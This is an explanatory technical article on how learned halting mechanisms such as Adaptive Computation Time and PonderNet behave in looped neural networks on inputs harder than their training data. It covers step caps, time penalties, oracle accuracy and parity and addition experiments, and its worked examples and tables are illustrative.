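# How learned halting behaves on inputs harder than the training data

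## How a network learns when to stop

Learned halting is a technique for neural networks that repeat one computation many times. After each repetition, a small trained part of the network takes the intermediate result and outputs a number, and a fixed rule uses these numbers to determine whether to continue or stop. The network can then use few repetitions on easy inputs and many on difficult ones, without a programmer choosing the count in advance. Training shapes when the network stops on inputs in the training data. The same rule must also stop the network on harder problems, but training does not directly determine when.

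Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested it on 34-digit numbers. The input doesn't specify how many repetitions a sum requires. The network could run at most 40 repetitions in training and 120 in the test, and its learned rule had to choose when to stop within that limit for each digit of the answer. The network still got over 99% of the 34-digit sums exactly right, and it ran longer for longer answers. Other networks with closely related stopping rules fail on comparable tests, so the details of the rules matter.

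### Repeated blocks and the halting unit

An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and the depth of the stack never changes. A recurrent network applies the same weights over and over to an internal state, so it can compute for longer without gaining any parameters. A looped transformer does this with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models: one block of layers updates the representation of every token in the sequence, and then the same block runs again on the result. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, write the update as

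$$H^{(t)} = \mathrm{Block}\big(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\big),$$

where $H^{(0)}$ is the encoded input. Adding it back every time keeps the original question in view. Some designs leave this out, and the 34-digit adder is one of them: its digits enter only before the first pass.

A *step* is one application of the block (many papers call it a loop or iteration). The *step cap* is the largest number of steps the experimenter allows. Because every step applies the same block, the cap can differ between training and testing.

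The halting unit is usually tiny. After step $n$ it reads the state $s_n$ and computes

$$h_n = \sigma(w \cdot s_n + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The same $w$ and $b$ serve at every step. The unit therefore has no step counter of its own; if the number of steps taken so far is to affect its output, the state has to carry that information.

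### Adaptive Computation Time

In the rule that Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced, usually shortened to ACT, the halting scores add up. The run ends at the first step $N$ where the total comes close enough to 1:

$$N = \min\{\,n : h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Graves set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 so the network could halt after one step. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so a threshold of exactly 1 would force at least two steps on every input. *LT2* (2026) uses the same rule and the same $\varepsilon$ in a looped transformer. Each token position keeps its own running total, and once a position halts, its state stays fixed while the others continue.

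Suppose the unit outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on four successive steps. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, so the network stops after step 4. The last score overshoots, and ACT replaces it with the remainder

$$R = 1 - (h_1 + \dots + h_{N-1}),$$

which is 0.2 here. The four weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 now sum to 1, and the network's answer is the average of the four steps' outputs under those weights. So an ACT network does not simply report what it had computed when it stopped. Graves expected this to do little harm, partly because training tends to pile nearly all the weight onto a single step.

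Nothing so far discourages long runs. Graves therefore added a charge for time to the ordinary prediction loss $L$:

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau\,(N + R).$$

In the example the penalty is $4.2\,\tau$. The step count $N$ is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot act on it, and Graves passed the gradient only through the remainder $R$. This pushes every halting score before the last upward with constant strength $\tau$, and the prediction error has to outweigh that push to keep the network running. Graves found the results quite sensitive to $\tau$ and saw no obvious way to choose it.

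Networks trained with a penalty on the expected number of steps, which looks like the more natural choice, learned to run for many steps while keeping the penalty small. They put a score just under the threshold on step 1, zeros on the steps after it, and the real answer on a much later step, with outputs large enough to dominate the average despite that step's tiny weight.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit and changed what its output means. They call the output $\lambda_n$, and it is a *hazard*: the probability of stopping at step $n$, given that the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping exactly at step $n$ follows by multiplication:

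$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1-\lambda_j).$$

Treated as hazards, the same four numbers as before, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, give stopping probabilities of 0.10, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.19. These sum to about 0.81, so the network is still running after step 4 in about one run out of five, whereas ACT would always have stopped by then. If the number of steps is capped, the leftover probability can go to the last permitted step.

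The training loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\,\mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y}_n) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big),$$

where $N$ now stands for the cap. The sum is the expected prediction loss: the loss of each step's answer $\hat{y}_n$ against the target $y$, weighted by the chance of stopping there. ACT averages the answers and scores the average. PonderNet scores each answer separately, so every step with a real chance of being the last has to be right on its own.

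The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It pulls the stopping distribution toward a geometric prior, the distribution produced by a constant hazard $\lambda_p$. Without a cap on the number of steps, the prior has a mean of $1/\lambda_p$ steps. This term discourages runs much longer than the prior mean and keeps some probability on every step, so that training continues to explore different depths. Its strength depends on $\beta$. The 34-digit adder used $\lambda_p = 0.25$, a prior mean of about four steps, with $\beta$ at only 0.01.

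Where a run ends depends on the stopping rule as well as the hazards. Banino and colleagues stop at random at each step with probability $\lambda_n$. Ibrahimli and colleagues stop once the accumulated stopping probability passes 0.2, and Kuo and colleagues, who train similar hazards by reinforcement learning, stop at the most probable step. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports models whose halting units predicted an average of under four steps out of a possible eight, but which ran almost all eight under a rule that exits at 90%. A reported "average number of steps" may be either this kind of prediction or a count of steps actually run.

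### What makes an input harder

An input is *harder than training* when it lies beyond the training range on some measurable axis, such as the number of bits, digits or operations, or the length of a path. Length is the most common axis, but it can be slightly misleading, because a longer input may require more sequential operations and is also unfamiliar simply because of its length.

Parity, the task of telling whether a string holds an odd or an even number of ones, lets researchers make a problem harder without making the input longer. Graves always presented vectors of 64 elements and varied how many of them were nonzero. Banino and colleagues did the same in their extrapolation test, using vectors of 96 elements with 1 to 48 nonzero in training and 49 to 96 in the test. In the addition experiment, by contrast, the number of tokens and the number of carries grow together.

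The number of steps a harder problem needs depends on the program that solves it. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives exact counts for particular programs: $n$ steps for the parity of $n$ bits and $n+1$ for adding two $n$-digit binary numbers. A trained network may have learned a different program. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) counts the transitions in the problem separately from the passes through the block, since one pass updates all positions at once. In one of the two models it analyzes, the computation advanced roughly one to two positions per pass. Parity can take far fewer than $n$ steps. The looped transformers in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reached near-ceiling accuracy on strings of up to 40 bits with only six steps available. A network that takes no more steps on longer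 inputs has therefore not necessarily failed, since it may be processing more of the input in each step.

### Three outcomes on a harder input

The halt step is the step at which the rule ends the run. As inputs get harder, it can rise (as it did for the adder), stay at the depths the network used in training, or come before the answer is ready. Graves saw it stay nearly constant even inside the training range. Parity networks with too high a time penalty took about the same number of steps regardless of the number of bits, and their error rate climbed sharply.

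A network can take more steps on harder inputs and still take too few. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer with ACT halting, trained to tell whether one node of a graph can be reached from another on paths of 1 to 5 hops. It took about 3 steps at 1 hop and about 4.5 steps at 8 to 12 hops, but from 8 hops on its accuracy was exactly chance. Taking fewer steps than there are hops doesn't by itself show that the network stopped too early, because each node halts separately and nodes still running can go on relaying information. The same network solved 6-hop questions at about 4.3 steps. Still, an extra step and a half looks meager for paths several times longer. Step counts cannot show whether a longer run would have produced the right answers. If it would have, the failure is *premature halting*.

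### How far beyond training

*Step-count extrapolation* means that a network runs for more steps on harder inputs than it does on its training inputs. The term covers claims of very different strength. For example, a network trained with a cap of 20 steps might halt on its training inputs after 3 steps on average and never later than step 7.

If a network averages 5 steps on harder inputs, more than its training average, its halting unit is responding to difficulty, but only by using depths where it often stopped in training. If it halts at step 9, beyond the largest halt step seen in training, its answer comes from a depth that training hardly tested. The amount of training signal that step received depends on the halting rule. PonderNet computes a loss at every step up to the cap, so step 9 received some signal, though with little weight. ACT stops computing once the cumulative halting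 probability reaches its threshold, so step 9 receives no signal after the network's halting behavior has stabilized in training.

If the network halts at step 25, it has exceeded the training cap. The block never ran that many times in a row during training, and both the block and the halting unit have to work on states that no training run produced. This is the strongest of the three claims, and an experiment can support it only if the test cap is higher than the training cap, as with the adder (40 in training, 120 in testing) or in the work of Kuo and colleagues (20 and 30).

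Such comparisons also need to use the same statistic on both sides. For each sum, Ibrahimli and colleagues report the latest halt step among the answer digits, which will be higher than an average over digits from the same run.

### Reading out every step

Researchers can override the stopping rule with a *forced exit*, which reads out the answer at a chosen step regardless of the halting unit's output. Forcing an exit at every step shows when the right answer appears and whether it lasts.

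The table shows an imaginary PonderNet-style network adding 47,586 and 35,847 over eight steps, the most it is allowed. The correct answer is 83,433. The network first adds each column without carrying and then passes one carry along per step.

| Step | Answer read out | Correct? | Hazard | Probability of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,323 | no | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 72,333 | no | 0.2 | 0.18 |
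| 3 | 72,433 | no | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 73,433 | no | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 83,433 | yes | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 83,433 | yes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 83,433 | yes | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 83,533 | no | cap | 0.02 |

A rule that stops at the most probable step halts prematurely, giving a wrong answer at step 3, two steps before the right one appears. With the same weights and hazards, a rule that waits until the cumulative halting probability reaches 90% stops at step 5 and gets the sum right. Random stopping succeeds in about 16% of runs. At step 8 the network no longer gives the right answer, a failure the literature calls *overthinking*.

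*Oracle accuracy* counts this input as solved, because at least one step gives the right answer. Kuo and colleagues define it for inputs of length $n$ as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{oracle}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{K \in \{1,\dots,n+2\}} \mathrm{acc}(\hat{y}_K, y)\Big],$$

the share of inputs for which some step up to $n+2$ is correct. Picking that step requires knowing the answer, so nobody can deploy an oracle. It is a diagnostic: if oracle accuracy is low, no stopping rule could have rescued the network within those steps. On binary additions longer than the training data, their looped transformers trained at a fixed 20 steps had an oracle accuracy of 34.2%, against 17.8% when they actually stopped at step 20. Much of what those networks could compute was lost by reading it out at the wrong time. But even a perfect choice of step would have left about two thirds of the sums wrong.

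Fan and colleagues also use "oracle" to mean that someone supplies the required number of steps, which is the same for every input of a given length. *PAR* (2026) uses the word the same way for a looped model that tracks a state through a long list of swaps. On lists 16 times longer than any in training, the model scored 93.2% when run for exactly the right number of steps and 92.9% with its learned stopping rule. Forcing it to run a few steps further brought accuracy close to zero.

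Best-step oracle accuracy can also overstate a network's ability when the answer is a single bit. Eight independent random guesses at a parity include at least one correct answer 99.6% of the time. Kuo and colleagues largely avoid this problem by requiring the whole output sequence to be correct.

Forcing an ACT model to stop at a fixed step changes when it stops and also removes the averaging over steps. In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) did this with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 82.7% with its own halting, at an average of 5 steps, and 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0% when forced to stop at 2, 4 and 8 steps. They attribute the learned rule's small advantage over the 4- and 8-step runs to ACT's weighted average, so the results give little evidence that the rule was choosing better moments to stop.

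## What limits the number of steps on a harder input

A network that has learned to add 20-digit numbers may need more steps to add 34-digit numbers, but hard and soft limits can keep it from taking them. Hard limits, such as the step cap, apply to every input. Soft limits come from the scores that the halting unit learned to output. They can restrict the number of steps on one harder input but not on another, and the network's specification doesn't show at what number of steps they take effect.

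### The step cap

The cap matters more when runs come close to it. Graves allowed 100 steps, but the trained networks used far fewer, so the cap mainly cut off very long runs early in training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* allowed six steps for arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, so a network that carried out one operation per step could not have finished the longest expressions.

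Kuo and colleagues tested their learned stopping rule with a cap of 30 steps on binary sums of up to 60 digits. A network that handles one digit per step would need about 60 steps for the longest sums, so the cap would end the run halfway, whatever the halting unit did.

The cap can also change which step a rule selects, because leftover probability usually goes to the last permitted step. Suppose the hazard is 1% at every step and the rule picks the most probable step, as in the work of Kuo and colleagues. With a cap of 30, each of the first 29 steps has at most a 1% chance of being the last, and step 30 gets the remaining 75%, so the rule picks step 30. With a cap of 60, it picks step 60. If the hazard is 20% at every step, the rule picks step 1 under either cap.

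Rules that stop at a cumulative probability threshold have a similar problem. In an example from *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, a token has 18% of its probability on the eighth and last step, so a rule with a 90% threshold can't stop it earlier. When runs reach the cap, their step counts are only lower bounds, because without the cap, runs with the same hazards might have stopped at step 9 or at step 90.

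### Choosing a depth in advance

Some networks set the number of steps before taking any. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) compares such a design with one that decides after each step. In the first design, a small network reads each token's representation before the looping starts and outputs $D$ scores, one for each depth from 1 to $D$. The token gets the depth with the highest score. $D$ was 6 for most of the paper's algorithmic tasks, so the network could not assign a token more than six steps. Raising $D$ after training would not help, because a seventh output would need its own weights, which training never set.

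The limit comes from the fixed list of step counts, but a method can choose the depth before the run begins without such a list. For example, Fan and colleagues' rule uses $n$ steps for the parity of $n$ bits, and it works for any $n$.

In the stepwise design, one halting unit scores the state after every step. Moosa and colleagues also stop this version after step $D$, but the unit doesn't depend on $D$, so the same weights could score the state after step $D+1$.

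They also argue that stepwise rules are more flexible in general. A stepwise unit reads states that exist only after further computation, so an early rule can't always match its decisions. This argument holds only if the early network is small, since a large enough one could run the whole loop internally and compute the stopping time in advance.

They argue that a stepwise rule can match any rule that chooses the depth early. In their proof sketch, the block leaves the state unchanged while the unit waits for the chosen depth. A unit without a step counter would then output the same hazard at every step, but it can still stop at a particular step because the cumulative probability keeps rising and the run ends once that probability reaches 0.5. A constant hazard of 11% ends the run at step 6, and a constant hazard of 1% ends it at step 69. A stepwise rule can therefore produce any depth if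 its hazard is tuned finely enough.

### How small scores add up

ACT stops once its halting scores total at least 0.99, so a halting unit that never outputs less than 0.1 ends every run by step 10. A run can reach 40 steps only if the first 39 scores average less than about 0.025.

Hazards accumulate as well, though by multiplication. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the probability of having stopped by step $n$ is $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, so a rule with threshold $q$ stops at step

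$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-\lambda)} \right\rceil.$$

The table gives the halt step for a unit that outputs the same score at every step.

| Score at every step | ACT, total of 0.99 | Cumulative probability 0.2 | Cumulative probability 0.5 | Cumulative probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 23 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 224 | 693 | 2,302 |

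A leftover hazard of 1% per step would be easy to miss in training. If the answer is ready at step 5, the four steps before it carry a combined risk of about 4% of stopping too soon, which adds little to the loss. Suppose the run stops once the cumulative halting probability reaches 0.2. On a problem that needs 30 steps, the same hazard then ends the run at step 23, even if the unit never outputs a high score.

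The 34-digit adder's threshold of 0.2 is demanding on long runs. To reach step 40, the first 39 hazards must average less than 0.6%.

Random stopping sets no maximum number of steps, but long runs quickly become rare. If the network has a 0.2 chance of halting at each step, only 1.4% of sampled runs continue past step 19. The network will therefore almost always stop before solving a problem that needs 20 steps, even with a cap of 1,000.

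In theory, many stepwise rules that add up scores or wait for a cumulative probability have a hard limit too. The parity network in Graves's experiments had 128 state units, each with a value between −1 and 1. The input to the halting unit therefore can't fall below a certain level, so its score always stays above some positive minimum, and the scores must eventually add up to 0.99. But if each of the 128 halting weights had a size of 0.1 and the bias were 1, this limit would be more than 100,000 steps. In practice, the number of steps depends on the scores the unit outputs on harder inputs, and these depend on training.

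### What the time penalty teaches

PonderNet's penalty for a long run is easy to calculate. If a network always stops at step $n$, its divergence from a geometric prior with hazard $\lambda_p$ is

$$-\ln\big(\lambda_p(1-\lambda_p)^{n-1}\big).$$

For step 30 and $\lambda_p = 0.25$, this comes to $1.39 + 29 \times 0.288$, or about 9.7 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural; a coin-flip guess at a yes-or-no question has a loss of 0.69 nats.) Weighting by $\beta = 0.01$ reduces this to about 0.1 nats.

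Each further step adds 0.288 nats to the penalty before weighting. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead chose a uniform prior for their four-step models so that the penalty would not favor any depth. With a uniform prior over 30 permitted steps, always stopping at the same step gives a penalty of $\ln 30$, or 3.4 nats, whether that step is the first or the last.

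Whether a charge of 0.1 shortens a run depends on how much the extra steps improve the answer. For fixed prediction losses $\mathcal{L}_n$, the stopping distribution that minimizes PonderNet's training loss is

$$p_n \propto p_G(n)\, e^{-\mathcal{L}_n/\beta}.$$

Suppose that on a parity problem, every answer before step 30 is a random guess and every answer from step 30 on is right. At $\beta = 0.01$, the exponential factor divides the probability of each early step by $2^{100}$, so an ideal halting unit would almost never stop before step 30. From step 30 on, it would stop at the prior's rate of 25% per step.

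At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is only $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The prior puts 0.024% of its probability on step 30 or later, which is now small enough that the ideal unit stops early and guesses in about four runs out of five. For this kind of question, guessing becomes more likely than not once the answer takes more than about 25 steps. Banino and colleagues trained their parity networks at $\beta = 0.01$, and *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* uses 0.01 for some models and 0.1 for others.

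By the same formula, if the hazard is near zero until the answer is ready and 25% afterwards, a threshold of 0.2 stops the run at the first correct step, 0.5 at the third, and 0.9 at the ninth. With its prior of 0.25 and threshold of 0.2, the adder would therefore stop before the answer is ready if the hazard rose even one step too soon.

These calculations assume that the network has already learned to use the later steps. Banino and colleagues found that PonderNet could not solve parity with $\lambda_p = 0.9$, a prior mean of about 1.1 steps. Always stopping at step 3 would have added only about 0.05 to the loss after weighting, far less than solving the problem would have removed. But early in training every answer is a guess, so the best stopping distribution is the prior, which gives step 3 less than 1% of the weight in the loss. The later steps probably got too little training signal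 to become useful. A prior that was too long did less harm. With a prior mean of ten steps, the networks still solved the task and settled at about three steps.

The network computes neither ACT's time penalty nor PonderNet's divergence at test time, so it isn't penalized for taking extra steps on a 34-digit sum. These penalties affect the run only through their influence on the weights during training.

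How the halting unit responds to a harder input depends largely on how its weights generalize. In ACT, the score at the halt step gets no gradient because the remainder replaces it, and later scores get none either. Training can therefore raise or lower the scores before the usual halt step, but it doesn't directly determine what the unit outputs later. If all training problems take between four and six steps, a unit that responds to unfinished work could fit them about as well as a unit that responds to some trace of elapsed time in the state. On a problem that takes 20 steps, the unit that responds to unfinished work could keep its scores low, while the one that responds to elapsed time would end the run at about step 6.

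### States that training never produced

A halting unit that keeps the run going past the training depth helps only if the block still updates the unfamiliar states correctly.

*LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) tested the block on its own, with the experimenters choosing the number of steps. The task was Rule 30, a cellular automaton that updates a row of zeros and ones by setting each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbors. Each step of the network had to perform one update, and training covered 1 to 12 updates. Rule 30 is chaotic, so a block that has only approximately learned the rule soon produces incorrect rows.

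In an ordinary looped transformer, the state carries over to the next step at full weight and the block adds its change on top. All 15 networks of this general kind, from three model families, fell below 95% accuracy somewhere after 18 to 31 steps. One of the families added the input back at every step, and it did no better. The simplest repair was to multiply the old state by 0.9 before adding the change:

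$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \Delta(x_t).$$

With this or one of several other forms of decay, 30 networks from six families remained almost perfectly accurate at 60 steps. Small errors in the state halved within 6 steps in these families, compared with at least 32 steps in the families without decay. But decay does not guarantee this accuracy, since only two of the five networks that combined it with a learned gate on the updates reached step 60.

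Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derive a limit of this sort for a simplified looped transformer, which has linear attention and no feed-forward layers. It has to tell which points of a graph are connected. Each step triples the distance that information has traveled, so too few steps miss long connections. Training also leaves a slight bias in the block toward treating all points as equally connected, and this bias compounds. If training stops at $K$ steps with a fraction $q$ of the graph's structure intact, the fraction remaining after $T$ steps is

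$$q^{(3^T-1)/(3^K-1)}.$$

For $K = 3$ and $q = 0.99$, this gives 75% after 6 steps, 43% after 7 and 8% after 8. The network eventually reports connections that don't exist. In the paper's example, a block trained for 3 steps on paths of four points correctly handled paths of 16 points at 6 steps, but failed with more or fewer steps. Training with more steps reduced the bias and widened the range of usable depths.

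*Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) reports a similar drop in language models. Every model in the paper performed best at the number of steps it was trained with, and one trained with 9 steps got much worse at 12.

Other networks tolerate extra steps because their state settles. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) shows that once each step moves the state by a small enough amount, further steps can't change the answer. Networks that settled did not get worse when they ran longer, and on Sudoku their accuracy on harder puzzles rose from 0.19 to 0.34 when they ran past the training depth. A settled state also gives the halting unit nearly the same input at every step, which makes its score nearly constant. From then on, the halt step follows the arithmetic in the table above. A settled hazard of 10% soon ends the run, while one of 0.1% leaves it running for hundreds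 of steps or until the cap.

Even when the state still contains the right answer, a readout may misread it at a depth not used in training. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured how much the confidence of two language models had to be rescaled at different depths to match their accuracy. In a model trained at exactly 8 steps, the correction varied by 0.57 over an eightfold range of depths. In a model trained with randomly chosen depths, it varied by 0.045 over a 32-fold range. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random depths. The paper measured word predictions, but a halting unit reads the same kind of state, and its output could drift in the same way. If the hazard drifted from 0.1% to 1%, the halt step would fall from 693 to 69 under a threshold of 0.5.

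Step-number embeddings can add a harder limit. Some looped transformers, including a variant in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), add a learned vector to the state before each pass that marks the step number. If training used 20 steps, there is no vector for step 21. The experimenter can reuse the last vector, but then every later pass is labeled step 20. Computing the vectors from a formula provides one for every step, though those past step 20 are still new to the network. Graves's networks have neither problem because their only marker is a flag that distinguishes the first step on an input from all later ones.

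### The maximum depth in training

If unfamiliar depths are the problem, a higher cap in training might help. Kuo and colleagues tested this on binary addition by training networks with their learned stopping rule under four caps. The training sums had fewer than 20 digits, and the test sums had 20 to 60.

| Training cap | Oracle accuracy on longer sums |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 26.26% |
| 10 steps | 48.70% |
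| 15 steps | 45.81% |
| 20 steps | 45.00% |

A cap of five steps was clearly too low, but raising it beyond ten brought no further gain. The differences among the three higher caps are small, given that training runs with a cap of 20 varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The ten-step result also suggests that the networks did not simply process one digit per step, since they would then have reached the cap before finishing the longer training sums.

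These oracle accuracies show how the training cap affected what the block could compute in up to 62 steps. We can't tell from them whether a higher training cap leads to longer runs on harder inputs, because they don't record when the halting unit would have stopped.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found a stronger effect of training depth. Their networks answered questions by following chains of facts. For example, finding the spouse of a song's performer takes two hops. All the networks in this comparison trained on chains of up to 12 hops. With extra steps at test time, networks trained with 6 steps could handle up to 14 hops, and networks trained with 8 steps could handle up to 19. Without extra steps, they struggled on chains longer than 12 hops. In a related experiment, networks trained with 4 steps or fewer gained nothing from running longer.

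*Beyond What Seems Necessary* supports the same conclusion. Its looped transformers needed only about two steps to do well on familiar problems, but their accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept improving up to about 36 steps, with or without step-number embeddings.

The difference in tasks may be enough to explain the disagreement with Kuo and colleagues. Another likely reason is how often training used the later steps. The 8-step networks of Kohli and colleagues ran all eight steps on every training example and were scored on the final answer. With the learned stopping rule, Kuo and colleagues scored the answer at a single step drawn from the halting unit's own distribution. The cap was 20 steps, but the unit could still assign late steps little probability, so they would get little training. When Kuo and colleagues instead trained networks at a fixed 10, 15 or 20 steps, the higher counts extended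 average accuracy to longer sums, though results varied more between training runs.

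## Step counts on longer parity and addition problems

Parity and addition are convenient tests of a learned stopping rule because the work each problem requires is easy to count. Graves used both to show that ACT takes more steps on harder inputs. But a network can do this throughout its training range and still fail on inputs beyond it, which only some of the experiments include.

### Graves's parity and addition networks

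In Graves's parity task, the input is a vector of 64 elements, of which between 1 and 64 are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. A recurrent layer of 128 units receives the whole vector at once. When the network could take only one step, its mean error was almost 40%, not much better than guessing. With ACT and a time penalty $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%.

Graves trained 20 networks at each penalty, all with the same architecture. At intermediate penalties, the step count appeared to grow linearly with the number of nonzero elements, and generally grew faster at lower penalties. At some of the lowest penalties, the count rose sharply after about 32 elements. Graves suspected that networks with a higher penalty compute the parity of a larger chunk of the vector at each step and then combine the results.

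In the addition task, the network reads up to five numbers of one to five digits each and outputs the running total. It solved the task at every penalty. For most networks, the step count grew roughly linearly with the number of digits, and at the highest penalties it grew by about one step per digit. Graves had expected this rate from an efficient version of long addition.

The parity plots cover the same 1 to 64 elements that the networks trained on, and the addition plots cover the same one to five digits, so none of these inputs was harder than the training data. The input layer cannot hold a 65th element or a sixth digit, so testing on harder inputs would have required leaving the upper part of each range out of training.

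Even within the training range, the step count doesn't always follow difficulty. Graves also trained networks to evaluate chains of one to ten logic gates, and some networks took more than ten steps on a single gate, the easiest case.

### How many steps these tasks require

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated both tasks and added networks that take the same number of steps on every input. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

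| Network | Average steps, parity | Average steps, addition |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, $\tau$ = 0.1 | 1.00 (not solved) | 1.01 (not solved) |
| ACT, $\tau$ = 0.01 | 1.81 | 5.08 |
| ACT, $\tau$ = 0.005 | 2.03 | 6.74 |
| ACT, $\tau$ = 0.001 | 2.04 | 11.91 (not solved) |
| Fixed number, smallest that worked | 2 | 3 |

Two steps were enough for the parity of up to 64 bits. A network of this size can compute parity in two steps by counting the nonzero elements. In the first step, two units respond to each element, one if it is 1 and the other if it is −1, which takes all 128 units. The sum of their outputs gives the count. In the second step, one unit switches on if the count is at least 1, another if it is at least 2, and so on up to 64. The output layer adds these units with alternating signs, so the total is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The trained networks may compute parity differently,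 but this method shows that parity doesn't need more steps for more bits when the network receives the whole vector at once.

Addition didn't need a step per digit either. Three steps were enough for numbers of up to five digits, but the ACT networks that solved the task averaged five to seven steps. A network's step count can therefore rise with the number of digits even when a fixed number of steps would be enough.

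Such compact solutions can fail on harder inputs. If training covers counts up to 48, nothing in the training data requires the counting network to learn a unit for 49. *PAR* describes a similar failure in tracking a state through a list of moves. When training started from a model that could already solve lists of up to 16 moves in a single pass, the model kept its one-pass solution instead of learning to process one move per step. Its accuracy fell more than halfway to chance at about 1.4 times the training length.

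### PonderNet on vectors with more nonzero elements

Banino and colleagues tested parity beyond the training range, using vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero elements in training and 49 to 96 in the test. Their description left some readers unsure whether the test vectors were also longer. In *how is the extrapolation variant of the parity problem defined*, a question on the statistics forum Cross Validated, a reader quotes an email from the paper's authors, who recall that every vector had 96 elements. If so, every input position was sometimes nonzero in training.

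Over 10 random seeds, PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on the harder vectors and took about 5 steps. ACT, with the same network architecture, did no better than chance.

The counting solution would fail this test. It has no units for counts above 48, so it would give the same answer for every harder vector and be right half the time. *ALTA* (2024), a paper on the programs that transformers can represent and learn, reports this limit in ordinary trained transformers, which handled some strings longer than those in training but not strings with more ones. Given its accuracy, PonderNet must have learned something that carries over to new counts, perhaps processing the vector in chunks while tracking the parity so far.

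The step count is harder to interpret. Banino and colleagues describe 5 steps as almost twice the number in their interpolation experiment, where PonderNet took about 3. But that experiment used separate networks, trained and tested on 64-element vectors with 1 to 64 nonzero elements. A better baseline would be the step count of the 96-element networks on vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero elements, which the paper doesn't give. Vector length alone could account for part of the difference. For example, the first step of the counting solution would need 192 units for 96 elements, but the network has only 128.

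Even taken at face value, the increase is far less than one step per bit. If all counts of nonzero elements are equally likely, the interpolation vectors average 32.5 and the harder vectors average 72.5. Two extra steps for 40 extra bits would mean about 20 bits per step. A network that handles the vector in large chunks could produce these numbers, but so could one that combines partial results in pairs, so that each extra step doubles the number of bits it can cover. Step counts for each number of nonzero elements could help distinguish the two.

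PonderNet also stops at random, so its average includes any steps it takes after the answer is ready. If it has a 50% chance of halting at each step from then on, it runs for one extra step on average; if the chance is 25%, it runs for three. A drop from 50% to 25% on unfamiliar vectors could therefore add two steps to the average even if the answer came no later. Forcing the network to stop at each step and checking its answer would show whether the answer came later.

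Training already covered a depth of 5 steps, since these networks had a step cap of 20. A network with a constant one-in-three chance of halting at each step averages 3 steps and puts about 20% of its halting probability on step 5 or later. The result is good evidence that PonderNet solves harder parity problems, but only weak evidence that it can run at depths rarely used in training.

ACT's failure could have come from stopping too early or from learning a solution that doesn't extend past 48. Banino and colleagues show its step count on the harder vectors only in a plot and don't discuss it. Even an exact step count wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because a network that recognizes only counts up to 48 stays at chance however long it runs, while one that works through the vector in chunks could stay at chance because it stops before the last chunk. The time penalty also matters,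 since even in the interpolation experiment ACT solved parity at only a few of the penalties tested, and the results varied a lot between seeds.

### Later parity tests

No published replication seems to break down PonderNet's step counts by the number of nonzero elements, and several later parity experiments don't ask the network to find the stopping point. Fan and colleagues tie the number of steps in training to the length of the string. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) does the same for strings of 1 to 20 bits, then freezes the looped block and uses strings of 20 to 40 bits to train an added component that lets the experimenter request a number of steps. On longer strings, the experimenter increases the requested number with the length. These experiments can show that a block works at new depths, but not that a halting unit would have run it for that many steps. *Adaptive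 Depth in Looped Transformers* did train halting units on parity, but it allowed at most six steps, so the count could not grow much.

*PAR* provides the clearest case of a model learning when to stop on inputs far longer than those in training. Its task resembles parity, but instead of a single odd-or-even bit, the model must track the order of five items, which has 120 possibilities, as a list of moves rearranges them. The model was trained on lists of up to 32 moves. On lists of 512 moves, its stopping signal stayed near zero until step 512 and then jumped to nearly 1.

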